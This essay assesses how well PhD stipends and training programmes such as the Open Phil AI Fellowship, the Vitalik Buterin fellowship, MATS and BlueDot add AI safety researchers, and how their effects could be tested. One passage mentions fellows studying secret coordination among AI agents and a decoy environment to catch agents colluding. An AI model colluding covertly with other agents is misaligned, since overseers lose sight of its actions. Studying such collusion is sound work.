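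He also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The calls may still have been good value, because they seem to have attracted more productive scientists.

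These prices are probably much too high for AI safety. Biomedical scientists buy single pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000, while someone who moves from image recognition to interpretability can keep using the same code and the same kind of computer. A new PhD student also has hardly any specialised knowledge to abandon, which is a good reason to pay students instead of trying to convert professors, whose whole research programmes would have to change. But the student needs a professor to supervise her, and the professor is the one who would find it hard to switch. A stipend is therefore likely to add the most safety research when an adviser's work is already close to safety and only funding keeps the adviser on other topics.

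The four to five years are harder to interpret. A PhD takes about that long, and a student who chose safety for the stipend may also go back to her first interest when it ends. But five years of training would give her specialised knowledge of safety, which may make her reluctant to leave the field, just as specialised knowledge made the NIH's scientists so reluctant to move.

### Finishing, staying and publishing

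The best evidence on what happens after a student enrols comes from the NSF fellowships. A fellowship lasts three years and in 2021 was worth $138,000 in total. NSF also publishes a list of honourable mentions, strong applicants who get no money from it and usually become research or teaching assistants. Comparing fellows with honourable mentions shows roughly what an outside stipend adds for a student the university would have paid anyway, as is usual in machine learning.

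Graddy-Reed and colleagues followed 3,678 fellows and honourable mentions from the competitions of 1995 to 2005. They matched the two groups on field, type of university, earlier publications and several other characteristics. The award raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points, in a sample where 85% finished. Fellows were more likely to go on to a postdoctoral post, but no more likely to take a research job of any kind. Over the ten years after the award, their running total of publications, including conference papers, was on average about 0.7 higher. By the end of that period, students in the sample had produced about 7.5 publications each.

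In the invented example, a gain of 2.5 percentage points would raise F from 0.85 to 0.875 and the added research from 0.51 years to about 0.53. To add much more research than this, a funder has to raise C by changing what students work on.

The true effects could be smaller still. NSF's reviewers read reference letters and personal statements that Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not match on, so the fellows may have been stronger students to begin with. Bartolone and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing honourable mentions only with fellows whom reviewers had put in the same quality group. The fellows were again more likely to finish their PhDs within ten years, though they didn't finish sooner, and they published more after graduating. They had also received less training in research and teaching, and held fewer research assistantships. University staff worried that fellows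 were missing out on experience with professors' larger projects.

Average effects may be of little use to a safety funder if a few people do most of the valuable work. Among the top 10% of publishers in each division of science, Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that fellows gained no extra papers, but found weak evidence of more citations. If the best students would have done well anyway, the stipend adds least for the people a funder most wants to pick. But this test is flawed because it selects people by how much they went on to publish, which the fellowship may have changed. In the matched sample, 12% of fellows reached the top group, compared with 7% of honourable mentions. If the fellowship helped some fellows get there, a comparison within the group would miss that effect.

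Neither evaluation measured whether students changed subject because of the money. They suggest that a stipend on top of university funding makes a modest difference to finishing and publishing, but is unlikely to keep people in research.

### When the money goes into higher pay

Research money can also end up paying the same people more. Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant part of any new government money becomes higher wages, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Calculations that ignore this may overstate what the spending achieves by 30 to 50%. Companies without government support have to pay the higher wages too, so they can afford less research.

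*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) cites Goolsbee's figures on a defence build-up that increased federal research spending by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee estimates that this increase raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

Romer turned this into a general objection to subsidising employers. Spending on scientists equals their number times their average wage. If the number is fixed, subsidised employers can only bid against one another, and the whole subsidy goes into pay. He thought governments should increase the supply of scientists instead. Among other things, he proposed a fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could use at any university and in any field of natural science or engineering. He wanted to offer it to a random group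 of school-leavers so that the government could test whether it worked. *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua, 2025) cites more recent work suggesting that training people may be the most direct way to increase innovation.

Other evidence is more favorable to subsidies for employers. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* cites a study of OECD countries and French firms, in which 10% more government-financed research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. Companies hired more research staff, so the increase wasn't just higher pay.

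In AI safety, Goolsbee's warning applies most clearly to money for hiring experienced researchers. There are few of them, so funding that lets one organisation offer higher salaries may mainly draw staff from another. The warning applies less to money for newcomers. American science as a whole can't easily recruit from outside itself, but AI safety is small compared with machine learning and can attract researchers from that field without much effect on their pay.

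Stipends can also start a bidding war. About a third of the fellows whom NSF chose between 2009 and 2011 told Bartolone and colleagues that some other fellowship was more desirable, mainly because it paid more or had more prestige. In computer science and most of the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about half. If several safety funders compete for the same twenty students, they raise stipends without adding anyone to the field.

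Romer's case for paying students applies only partly to safety research. He wanted more scientists of any kind, so he had little reason to care what they studied. A safety funder that supports someone already doing a machine learning PhD doesn't add a scientist, so it increases safety research only if it changes her topic. His account of the 1980s and 1990s suggests that extra researchers might come from among foreign students. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering PhDs awarded each year in the US rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens and from about 4,500 to 9,000 for non-citizens. NSF fellowships exclude most foreign students, but a philanthropist could fund them.

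He also describes how subsidies paid for more training without paying for more permanent jobs. The number of recent PhDs working in American universities rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, while the number with faculty jobs stayed near 8,500. All the growth was in postdoctoral and other temporary posts. N is low in a market like this.

### Work that comes too late

Research done during a PhD may arrive after it could have helped. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that further safety work comes too late, because somebody has already built the dangerous systems or AI does the research better than the student could. Work that appears at the end of a five-year PhD then has (1 − h)^5 of the value it would have today, which is 59% at h = 10% and 33% at h = 20%. NSF fellows took almost six years on average, and a six-year PhD lowers these figures to 53% and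 26%.

During 2025 and 2026, people entering the field disagreed about whether to start a PhD, and much of the disagreement was about h. Those against could point to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research in 2027, when a student who started in autumn 2026 would be in her first or second year. The group members' own median dates were somewhat later. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. At least thirteen such doublings fit into a five-year PhD, which would make the tasks roughly 10,000 times as long if the trend held.

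Those in favour could cite *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters (forecasters with good track records). Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

If the risk is the same every year, a forecast gives a rough value for h. The values in the table are based on the date by which a person thinks there is a 50% chance that safety work will have come too late, with time measured from the end of 2026.

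| Even chance by the end of | h | Value kept after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29% | 18% |
| 2030 | 16% | 42% |
| 2035 | 7% | 68% |
| 2050 | 3% | 87% |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, even if you trust the institute's panel. It uses a definition that requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it could be too late for safety research to help well before AI reaches that point. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The top row may be too pessimistic, because some research will stay useful after AI systems have taken over much of the work.

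Defenders of the PhD reply that students publish before they graduate, whereas the discount of (1 − h)^5 assumes that all their work arrives at the end of the fifth year. Suppose instead that a student produces nothing in her first year, and then 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of her work in the next four (invented shares). Her work then keeps 66% of its value at h = 10%, instead of 59%, and 42% at h = 20%, instead of 33%. The improvement is modest because most of the work still comes late. Graddy-Reed and colleagues also found a delay among the NSF fellows, who began to publish noticeably more than the honourable mentions only three years after the award. Publication is probably faster in machine learning, because researchers there publish mainly at annual conferences.

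Early papers matter most to people who expect few useful years of research. At h = 20%, a researcher can expect four more useful years, 2.7 of them during the five-year PhD. At h = 10%, she can expect nine, 5.3 of them after she graduates. Someone who expects the shorter period should judge a PhD mainly by the research she could do during it, and look for an adviser who would let her start on safety in the first year.

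She should also compare the PhD with what she would do otherwise. Suppose she could take a safety job now and produce one unit of research a year. As a student she would produce half a unit a year for five years, then one and a half units a year because she would be better trained. These numbers are invented too. At h = 10%, the PhD produces slightly more research than the job, 9.8 units against 9. At h = 20%, the job produces more, 4 units against 3.3. The two are equal at about 13%, where the chance that time runs out before graduation is exactly one half.

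Many applicants don't have that job offer. Safety fellowships reject the great majority of people who apply, and someone who would otherwise spend five years on unrelated software gives up no safety research by doing a safety PhD, even at h = 20%. A student can also leave early if a good job comes up or AI progress suddenly accelerates. Some people who disagree about PhDs may therefore each be giving good advice, but to people in different situations.

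A funder that is unsure about h could promise one year of support at a time and stop if the degree no longer looked worthwhile. But a student with a five-year offer from her university might reasonably prefer the university's offer, even if she had to work on someone else's topic.

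## What the machine learning PhD fellowships produced

Two programmes have paid for whole machine learning PhDs, hoping to get more safety research. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose five classes of fellows for the Open Phil AI Fellowship between 2018 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in 2021. Neither programme is taking applications in autumn 2026, and neither funder seems to have published a full account of what its fellows went on to do.

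### Forty fellows and $8.7 million

Open Philanthropy published a page for each class, with the number of fellows and the total it expected to spend on them over five years. The last column of the table is that total divided by the number of fellows.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
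| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| Total | 40 | | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives different figures for two of the classes. It lists $1,135,000 for 2018, and five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021. Five fellows is probably right, since Open Philanthropy's page mentions four but profiles five. The average is close to $220,000 with either set of figures.

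A student who drew the stipend and research budget for a full five years would have received $250,000 before tuition. The average is lower because funding ended after the fifth year of the PhD, and many fellows were already in their second year or later when they won. Adam Gleave, in the 2022 class, was in his fifth year. The 2022 average also looks low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. If the $1.84 million covers only Open Philanthropy's share, counting each of those five as half a fellow raises the average to about $216,000.

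Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 5% of applicants in every year for which it gave a number, and about 1% in 2021. Some fellows already had major achievements when they were chosen. Noam Brown, in the 2018 class, had built the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, in the same class, was a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Two of the eight fellows in 2019 had won best paper awards in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers like these would have published a good deal without the fellowship, so a long list of their papers is weak evidence of its effect.

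### From a broad mandate to catastrophic risk

At first, the fellowship was only loosely about safety. Open Philanthropy chose the 2018 class for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. It gave them a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. It also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to build a community. The 2021 class was open to students interested in any research topic within AI, according to the call reprinted in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020).

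The programme's aim had narrowed by its last description, Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*. The funder now wanted students whose research would make advanced AI systems less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk. Applicants had to explain in a two-page statement how their work would do this, and the funder looked for "a compelling case". Two staff members and some outside machine learning researchers would read the statement.

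Even then, Open Philanthropy was choosing people more than projects. It thought a student's motives and reasoning could be a better guide than her immediate plans, so an applicant could get in without a safety project if she reasoned carefully about the risks. Fellows weren't bound by the plans in their statements, and could change topic within AI, move to another university, or defer the money during an internship. A stipend on these terms makes it easier for a student to switch to safety if she wants to, but doesn't require her to stay if she loses interest.

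According to the same page, the fellowship is "on pause until further notice". The page gives no reason, and Open Philanthropy's list of the fellowship's grants ends with the 2022 class. The funder had a second programme for people early in their careers, which could also pay for graduate study, and it automatically considered the fellowship's applicants for that too. So the pause doesn't necessarily mean that the funder had decided PhDs were a bad investment.

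### An outside check in 2021

The only outside check of the fellows' research seems to date from December 2021, when a reviewer who surveyed AI safety organisations every year for donors scanned the abstracts of papers on the 2018 and 2019 fellows' websites. Over half of the fifteen fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and only two had co-authored a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant.

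The reviewer gathered that Open Philanthropy had partly intended this, since the fellowship was not meant to be specific to safety. Open Philanthropy suggested that part of the purpose was to build a community, which puzzled the reviewer, who had seen little evidence that the winners worked together. A community can have benefits other than joint papers. For example, a conversation at one of the gatherings might lead a student to switch to safety, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happened.

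This evidence is weak. One person did the scan and published neither a definition of "relevant" nor a list of who met it, so nobody can repeat the scan. The reviewer didn't claim to be an expert on technical papers and knew that abstracts can mislead. In the same survey, the reviewer praised a paper on imitation learning that never named the alignment problem it was meant to address. The connection was clear only from a blog post about the paper, and the reviewer wondered whether the name was left out because of academic referees.

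The scan also came early, when the 2019 class had held its awards for about two and a half years. At least one fellow in each class was just starting a PhD when selected. In Graddy-Reed and colleagues' study, NSF fellows took three years to publish more than the honourable mentions. But machine learning students publish quickly, and most of the fellows in the scan had started their PhDs before they won. Three years of papers is enough to see what somebody is working on, but may not be enough to judge the quality of the work.

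With fifteen people, the numbers are also very uncertain. If two out of fifteen write a highly relevant paper, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 40%. A scan of two classes can easily miss a programme's few best people. Dan Hendrycks, a fellow from the 2020 class, led a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety. The reviewer discussed that paper elsewhere in the survey but didn't count it for the fellowship, because the scan stopped at the 2019 class.

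There was no comparison group. Open Philanthropy selected fellows for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, so they would probably have published more safety-relevant work than their classmates even without the money. If one in twenty machine learning students at the same universities had published such work (an invented share), fifteen ordinary students would include about one who had. Six or seven in a group of fifteen fellows would then look impressive even if the money had made no difference. A better comparison would be with the best of the 340 or more applicants Open Philanthropy turned down in those two years.

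The reviewer also declared conflicts of interest that they couldn't disclose, and told readers to assume these might affect any organisation in the survey. According to the survey, nearly everyone capable of judging Open Philanthropy's work had taken its money or might want to. These pressures seem more likely to have softened criticism than to have led to unfounded criticism, so the basic finding, that most of the early fellows weren't publishing safety research by 2021, is probably right. The programme wasn't limited to safety, so the fellows did what they had agreed to do, but that doesn't make the programme a better way to buy safety research.

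### A looser and a stricter rule

Nobody seems to have repeated the check for all five classes. The profiles on Open Philanthropy's class pages are a rough substitute. They describe what each of the 41 fellows wanted to study at the time of the award, but not what they did afterwards.

The result depends heavily on what counts as safety research. The looser rule uses Open Philanthropy's three categories: interpretability, reward learning (getting AI systems to learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback) and reliability (making systems behave as intended on unfamiliar or hostile inputs). The stricter rule counts only fellows whose profile mentions alignment, in the sense of making AI fit human values, preferences or reasoning.

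| Class | Fellows profiled | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | 29 | 10 |

The share of fellows who planned to do safety research was 71% under the looser rule and 24% under the stricter one. A few cases are borderline under the looser rule. Open Philanthropy also regarded the theory of how neural networks learn as a kind of interpretability, and adding the people who studied it would bring the total to 32.

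The two rules differ mainly on fellows like Aditi Raghunathan and Peter Henderson, who pass the looser rule but fail the stricter one. Raghunathan, in the 2018 class, wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable and fair, especially when somebody is trying to fool them. Open Philanthropy's 2020 profile of Henderson describes work on robust decision-making and on thorough ways of testing whether systems perform as expected. Such work could be important for controlling very capable systems, or it could mainly improve ordinary products. Brown passes neither rule, and neither does Aidan Gomez of the 2019 class, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is closer to capabilities research.

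Of the fifteen fellows in the first two classes, nine meet the looser rule and one meets the stricter rule. These counts are close to what the reviewer found by scanning the fellows' papers, which was at most seven fellows with something relevant and two with something highly relevant. The simplest explanation for why the early classes produced little safety research is that Open Philanthropy chose many people who had never planned to work on safety.

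Seven of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class pass the stricter rule, compared with three of the thirty before them. Some of the increase may be because more machine learning researchers were using the word "alignment" by 2022. Some of it comes from the five fellows whom the Future of Life Institute had also chosen, four of whom pass. But three of the other six also pass, so Open Philanthropy's own choices had probably changed.

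The stricter rule also leaves out people who clearly should count. One is Gleave, who was already helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund when he won. Another is Johannes Treutlein, the MATS alumnus now working on alignment at Anthropic. In his Open Philanthropy profile, Treutlein said he hoped to keep AI systems safe as they become more capable, but he didn't use the word "alignment".

A fellowship is less likely to change what people work on if they are already committed to safety. At least three members of the 2022 class, Treutlein among them, had co-authored papers on safety topics in 2021, before their awards. Several had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Fellows like these will make a programme's record look much better, but their output may overstate the award's effect.

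One of their classmates, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. As a professor, she can supervise safety students, which is the result a PhD funder should hope for most, given how much the field depends on mentors. But Jin and Treutlein are easy to trace because other programmes list them among their winners or alumni, so we can't infer from their careers what the other 39 are doing.

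### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute wanted existential safety research from the start. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced fellowships for work on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to reduce that risk. The fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They paid $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research, the same as Open Philanthropy's.

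According to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), the first round was for people who would start a PhD in 2022, rather than existing students. The Future of Life Institute would pay shortlisted candidates' application fees at up to five universities and invite them to a session on where in academia they could do AI safety research. These students could still choose a department with a suitable adviser, whereas many Open Phil fellows already had an adviser.

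The institute later admitted existing students, but only those who would not otherwise have funding to work on existential safety. Open Philanthropy set no such limit. The institute's condition is a sensible way to avoid replacing money that students would have had anyway, if applicants answer honestly. A research assistant tied to her adviser's project could qualify, but a student with a secure university stipend and a free choice of topic should not.

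Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* also gives a much narrower definition of safety research than either rule above. The work must either analyse the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe or be technical research that could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability counts only to the extent that it helps predict whether a system could cause such a catastrophe. Work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars, or on making AI systems generally more competent, doesn't automatically count, but an applicant can include it if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Many of the 29 Open Phil fellows who pass the looser rule would have needed such a plan to meet this definition.

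The institute names fifteen winners: eight in 2022, three in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. It shared the costs of five of the 2022 winners with Open Philanthropy, so the two programmes supported 51 different people, although their lists total 56 names.

The institute lists fifteen papers under "Results". Eleven come from Jin's lab, and the other four have Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar or Yawen Duan among their authors. One, by Casper, Chen, Anwar and others, is a 2023 survey of the open problems and basic limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ten of the fifteen winners have no papers on the list. Poor record-keeping probably explains this more than idleness does, because Treutlein is one of the ten and the institute still gives his affiliation as Berkeley.

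Some papers on the list don't obviously meet the institute's own definition. Judging by their titles, several from Jin's lab are about political bias, content moderation in different countries, and attitudes to human rights. These may belong to a larger plan for reducing existential risk, but the list includes no explanation of how. Another paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, the year of Jin's award, so she had probably done most of the work before the money could make much difference.

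The Future of Life Institute says its fellows have had a "deep and lasting impact" and have joined leading institutions. It doesn't publish a placement rate, a comparison with rejected applicants, or the number of fellows who finished. It says it has "No results to show yet" for its sister programme for postdoctoral researchers, which chose its first fellows in 2022.

Its terms also show how much the score depends on who is judging the results. The institute thinks that working for a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong, binding regulation is a net negative for humanity, even on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. New fellows must confirm that they know this view. They also agree to give half of their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to charity if they take such a job within two years of finishing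 the fellowship.

On the institute's view, Treutlein's move to Anthropic was a loss, though most training programmes would report a graduate on Anthropic's alignment team as a success. The institute had paid for half of his fellowship. The pledge may also deter students who hope to join a company's safety team, since they have a good reason to take their university's money instead. That would leave the institute with applicants who prefer universities and nonprofits. The institute may want this, but it would make its fellows' later careers even harder to compare with those of other programmes' graduates.

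The Future of Life Institute announces in *Fellowships* that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 for any of its fellowships, including those for postdoctoral researchers and for work on US-China AI governance. It wants to reassess the programme's direction and has given no date for a decision.

### Newer money for doctoral students

At least one newer funder is still choosing doctoral students. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict or collusion, selected its first PhD fellows in 2025. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces a second group of 14, chosen from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. One fellow will study how AI agents might coordinate in secret, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents to catch other agents colluding.

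Unlike the two older schemes, this one gives most fellows budgets for computing, conferences and other expenses, but no stipend to replace what the university pays them. Only those who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which can't be more than two or three people, also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years. The scheme must therefore cost far less per person than a full fellowship. Its funding is also less likely to replace money the university would have spent anyway, but a fellow who works as a research assistant may still be tied to her adviser's project.

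At least nine of the 14 fellows were already PhD students when the foundation announced the awards, and one of those nine had an NSF fellowship. Three of the 14 had attended MATS or were still attending, so any success they have will also appear in MATS's figures. The foundation has no results yet.

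## How to test whether training made the difference

Neither the two older PhD fellowships nor the shorter programmes have published a comparison of their participants with rejected applicants. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes reviewed the published results of 17 of them, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with any other group or announced before a cohort began which results would count as success. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats beside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

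The auditor used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the programme's own page. Such an audit can only cover what programmes publish. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed studies of the programme's impact but never released them, so they may be good, but outsiders can't check. The lack of evidence is easy to explain, since most of the programmes are small and few have staff trained in evaluation. It would also be fairly easy to fix, because the programmes turn away most applicants, and the auditor found that they score applications numerically and keep everyone's contact details, which is most of what a decent study needs.

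### Two conditions for a real gain

The auditor said a placement has made the field bigger only if the person would not have got the post without the programme and the post would not otherwise have gone to somebody equally good. These conditions are close to C and N in the formula for the PhD stipend, and a placement rate measures neither.

Hardly anyone has tested the first condition. In January 2024, someone who had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships publicly asked for help estimating what share of alumni would have entered AI safety anyway. The auditor found no sign that anyone had tried.

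The second condition is harder to test because only employers know who else they could have hired. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this by reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person it hired, though we can't tell from this how good the next candidate was. For junior posts, the next candidate was probably good, since MATS Research heard in 23 interviews in late 2025 that many juniors were entering the field and too few senior people could supervise them.

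### What alumni surveys can show

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of roughly 157 (46%) responded. Of those, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. The rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the rate for all alumni was 57%.

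By coincidence, 78% also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only alumni with a publication could sensibly answer, so this 78% is probably a share of fewer than 72 people. It also combines two very different answers, because someone who sees a one in five chance that they wouldn't have written the paper can honestly choose "possibly".

Even if all alumni answered a survey, they would be guessing what they would have done without the programme, and many would be grateful to the people who helped them, which could bias their answers. A former head of BlueDot's safety courses wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so the organisers can never know which later steps were due to the course.

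About a third of MATS alumni say they would have taken part without a stipend. This is weak evidence that they would have gone into alignment research without MATS, because someone who comes without a stipend still gets a mentor, an office and housing, and may not have been able to get a mentor any other way. The auditor may still be right that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, in which case the alumni's success may reflect how well MATS selects people rather than how well it trains them. Their answers are better evidence of how much the stipend affects participation. Partly because of answers like these, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, and it estimated that this let it admit about 18 more fellows.

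It is better to ask fellows about their concrete plans, before the programme has had any effect. At the start of that winter's programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing if it didn't exist. Of those who answered, 24% expected to be doing alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with a mentor, and 21% work at a technology company outside alignment. So more than a third would have spent that winter on alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor. The answers cover only that winter, and some of the people at technology companies might have moved into safety a year later.

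### Looking alumni up

A programme can avoid the problem of missing answers by looking up its alumni in public records. AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into project teams under a mentor, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do this. Holton and Yagudin tracked 101 people from three of the camps and also surveyed participants from all of them. Their estimate of how many people the camp had turned into safety researchers depended heavily on which method they used.

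| Who counts as a new researcher | Share |
|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp (not counting the camp project) | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, without people who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, if the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't answer | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

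The highest figure is 13 times the lowest. Holton and Yagudin trusted the 7.9% most and thought the true rate was probably between 5% and 10%. Arb's directors are camp alumni, and they and the organisers could comment on a draft, but the published assessment includes the unflattering 1.6%. It also warns that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so even those who seem to have changed direction may not have needed the camp to do so. All four rows cover only people who attended.

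BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* used application forms to establish what people were doing before the course, which is more reliable than asking them to remember. Of the 342 people BlueDot admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety. When BlueDot looked them up later, it found 123 who were, a gain of 105. But 85 of those 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on safety. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. The course therefore brought in about 6% of its students if only those 20 count, and 31% if all 105 do. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it could have narrowed this range by looking up the people it rejected.

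### People just above and just below the cutoff

Rejected applicants are a useful comparison group because they wanted the same training at the same time, but the lowest-ranked were much weaker than those admitted. A near-miss comparison therefore uses only the few lowest-ranked people admitted and the few highest-ranked people rejected. If the two groups were about equally good when they applied, a later difference between them is probably due to admission.

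Whether they are equally good depends on how precisely a programme can rank people. LawrenceC's post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* includes a rough test. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. On a ten-point scale, the researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time and then rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37. Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so 1.37 points is nearly half of that range. The two people with the highest current ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

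The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory and didn't take the results too seriously. Knowing how people turned out probably made the remembered ratings more accurate than the real first impressions, so the true noise may be larger. But many MATS mentors set applicants demanding questions and tasks, which should produce a more reliable ranking than one conversation would. Noise in the scores makes it harder to choose fellows but helps with evaluating a programme, because applicants who just missed the cutoff are then a fair comparison for those who just got in.

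A regression discontinuity adjusts for the remaining difference in quality. The evaluator plots each applicant's later outcome against their application score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Suppose each extra point on the application raises the chance of a safety career by two percentage points, whether or not the person gets in. Admitted applicants who scored five points higher on average would then be ten percentage points more likely to have a safety career, even if the programme had no effect. The slope of the lines accounts for that difference, so the evaluator counts only a jump at the cutoff as the programme's effect.

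Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works only if all of them were scored by the same standard. If staff move a favourite from just below the cutoff to just above it, the two groups are no longer alike. Reviewers can also have different ideas of a good candidate without realising it. A programme can check for this with little extra work by comparing the scores that different reviewers gave the same application.

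### A worked case from research grants

No AI safety programme has published such a study, so the best example comes from the Netherlands. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a €250,000 grant for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. The Dutch research council funded every applicant above a cutoff score and none below it. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

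| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. As a check, Bol and colleagues compared other neighbouring ranks, such as the best losers with slightly weaker losers. They found no comparable jump in the chance of applying for or winning a mid-career grant, which suggests that the first grant caused the difference.

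But publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff. The grant improved people's careers without measurably improving their research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom. Winners of early grants later raised more money but had no other advantage in the sample as a whole, although women who won did gain in citations. A placement rate also measures careers, and a safety fellowship could improve job outcomes in a near-miss test without adding any research, so the test should measure both jobs and research.

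Part of the Dutch gap also arose because rejected applicants applied less often for the next grant, which wasn't explained by their leaving academia or moving abroad. A near-miss comparison therefore measures the benefit of getting in plus the harm of rejection. A programme that taught nothing would look effective if it discouraged many of the applicants it narrowly rejected. This harm may be real in AI safety, since LawrenceC knows a few people who gave up on the field after MATS or another programme turned them down.

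A later study repeated the comparison on 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners won a later grant, compared with 15% of losers. Among those close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. The study estimated that winning added about 3 percentage points, and even that estimate is uncertain. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants arose because the winners were already stronger. A training programme that compared all its alumni with all its rejected applicants could exaggerate its effect just as much.

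Evaluators also need to follow everyone, including people who leave the field. According to *Early-career setback and future career impact*, scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant later did better than narrow winners, although they had received less NIH money in the first five years. The 14-programme study found the same among people who applied again, but the difference disappeared when it followed everyone near the cutoff. The most likely explanation is that rejected applicants with weaker records stopped applying, so the ones who remained looked unusually good. MATS could look harmful in the same way if an evaluator compared its alumni's papers with those of rejected applicants still working on safety.

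### Drawing lots

A lottery is the most convincing design. The programme admits its clear favourites, rejects applicants who clearly aren't ready, and draws lots among the rest. If 60 people compete for the last 30 places, the 30 who get in and the 30 who don't will differ only by chance. Romer wanted the American government to test his graduate fellowship this way.

Strong candidates already lose places by chance if reviewers can't reliably tell the 55th candidate from the 65th, but some people find it unfair to use a draw. A programme can announce the rules before anyone applies. It could also give unsuccessful candidates a certificate saying that they were good enough to enter the draw, which might reduce the discouragement that distorts an ordinary near-miss comparison.

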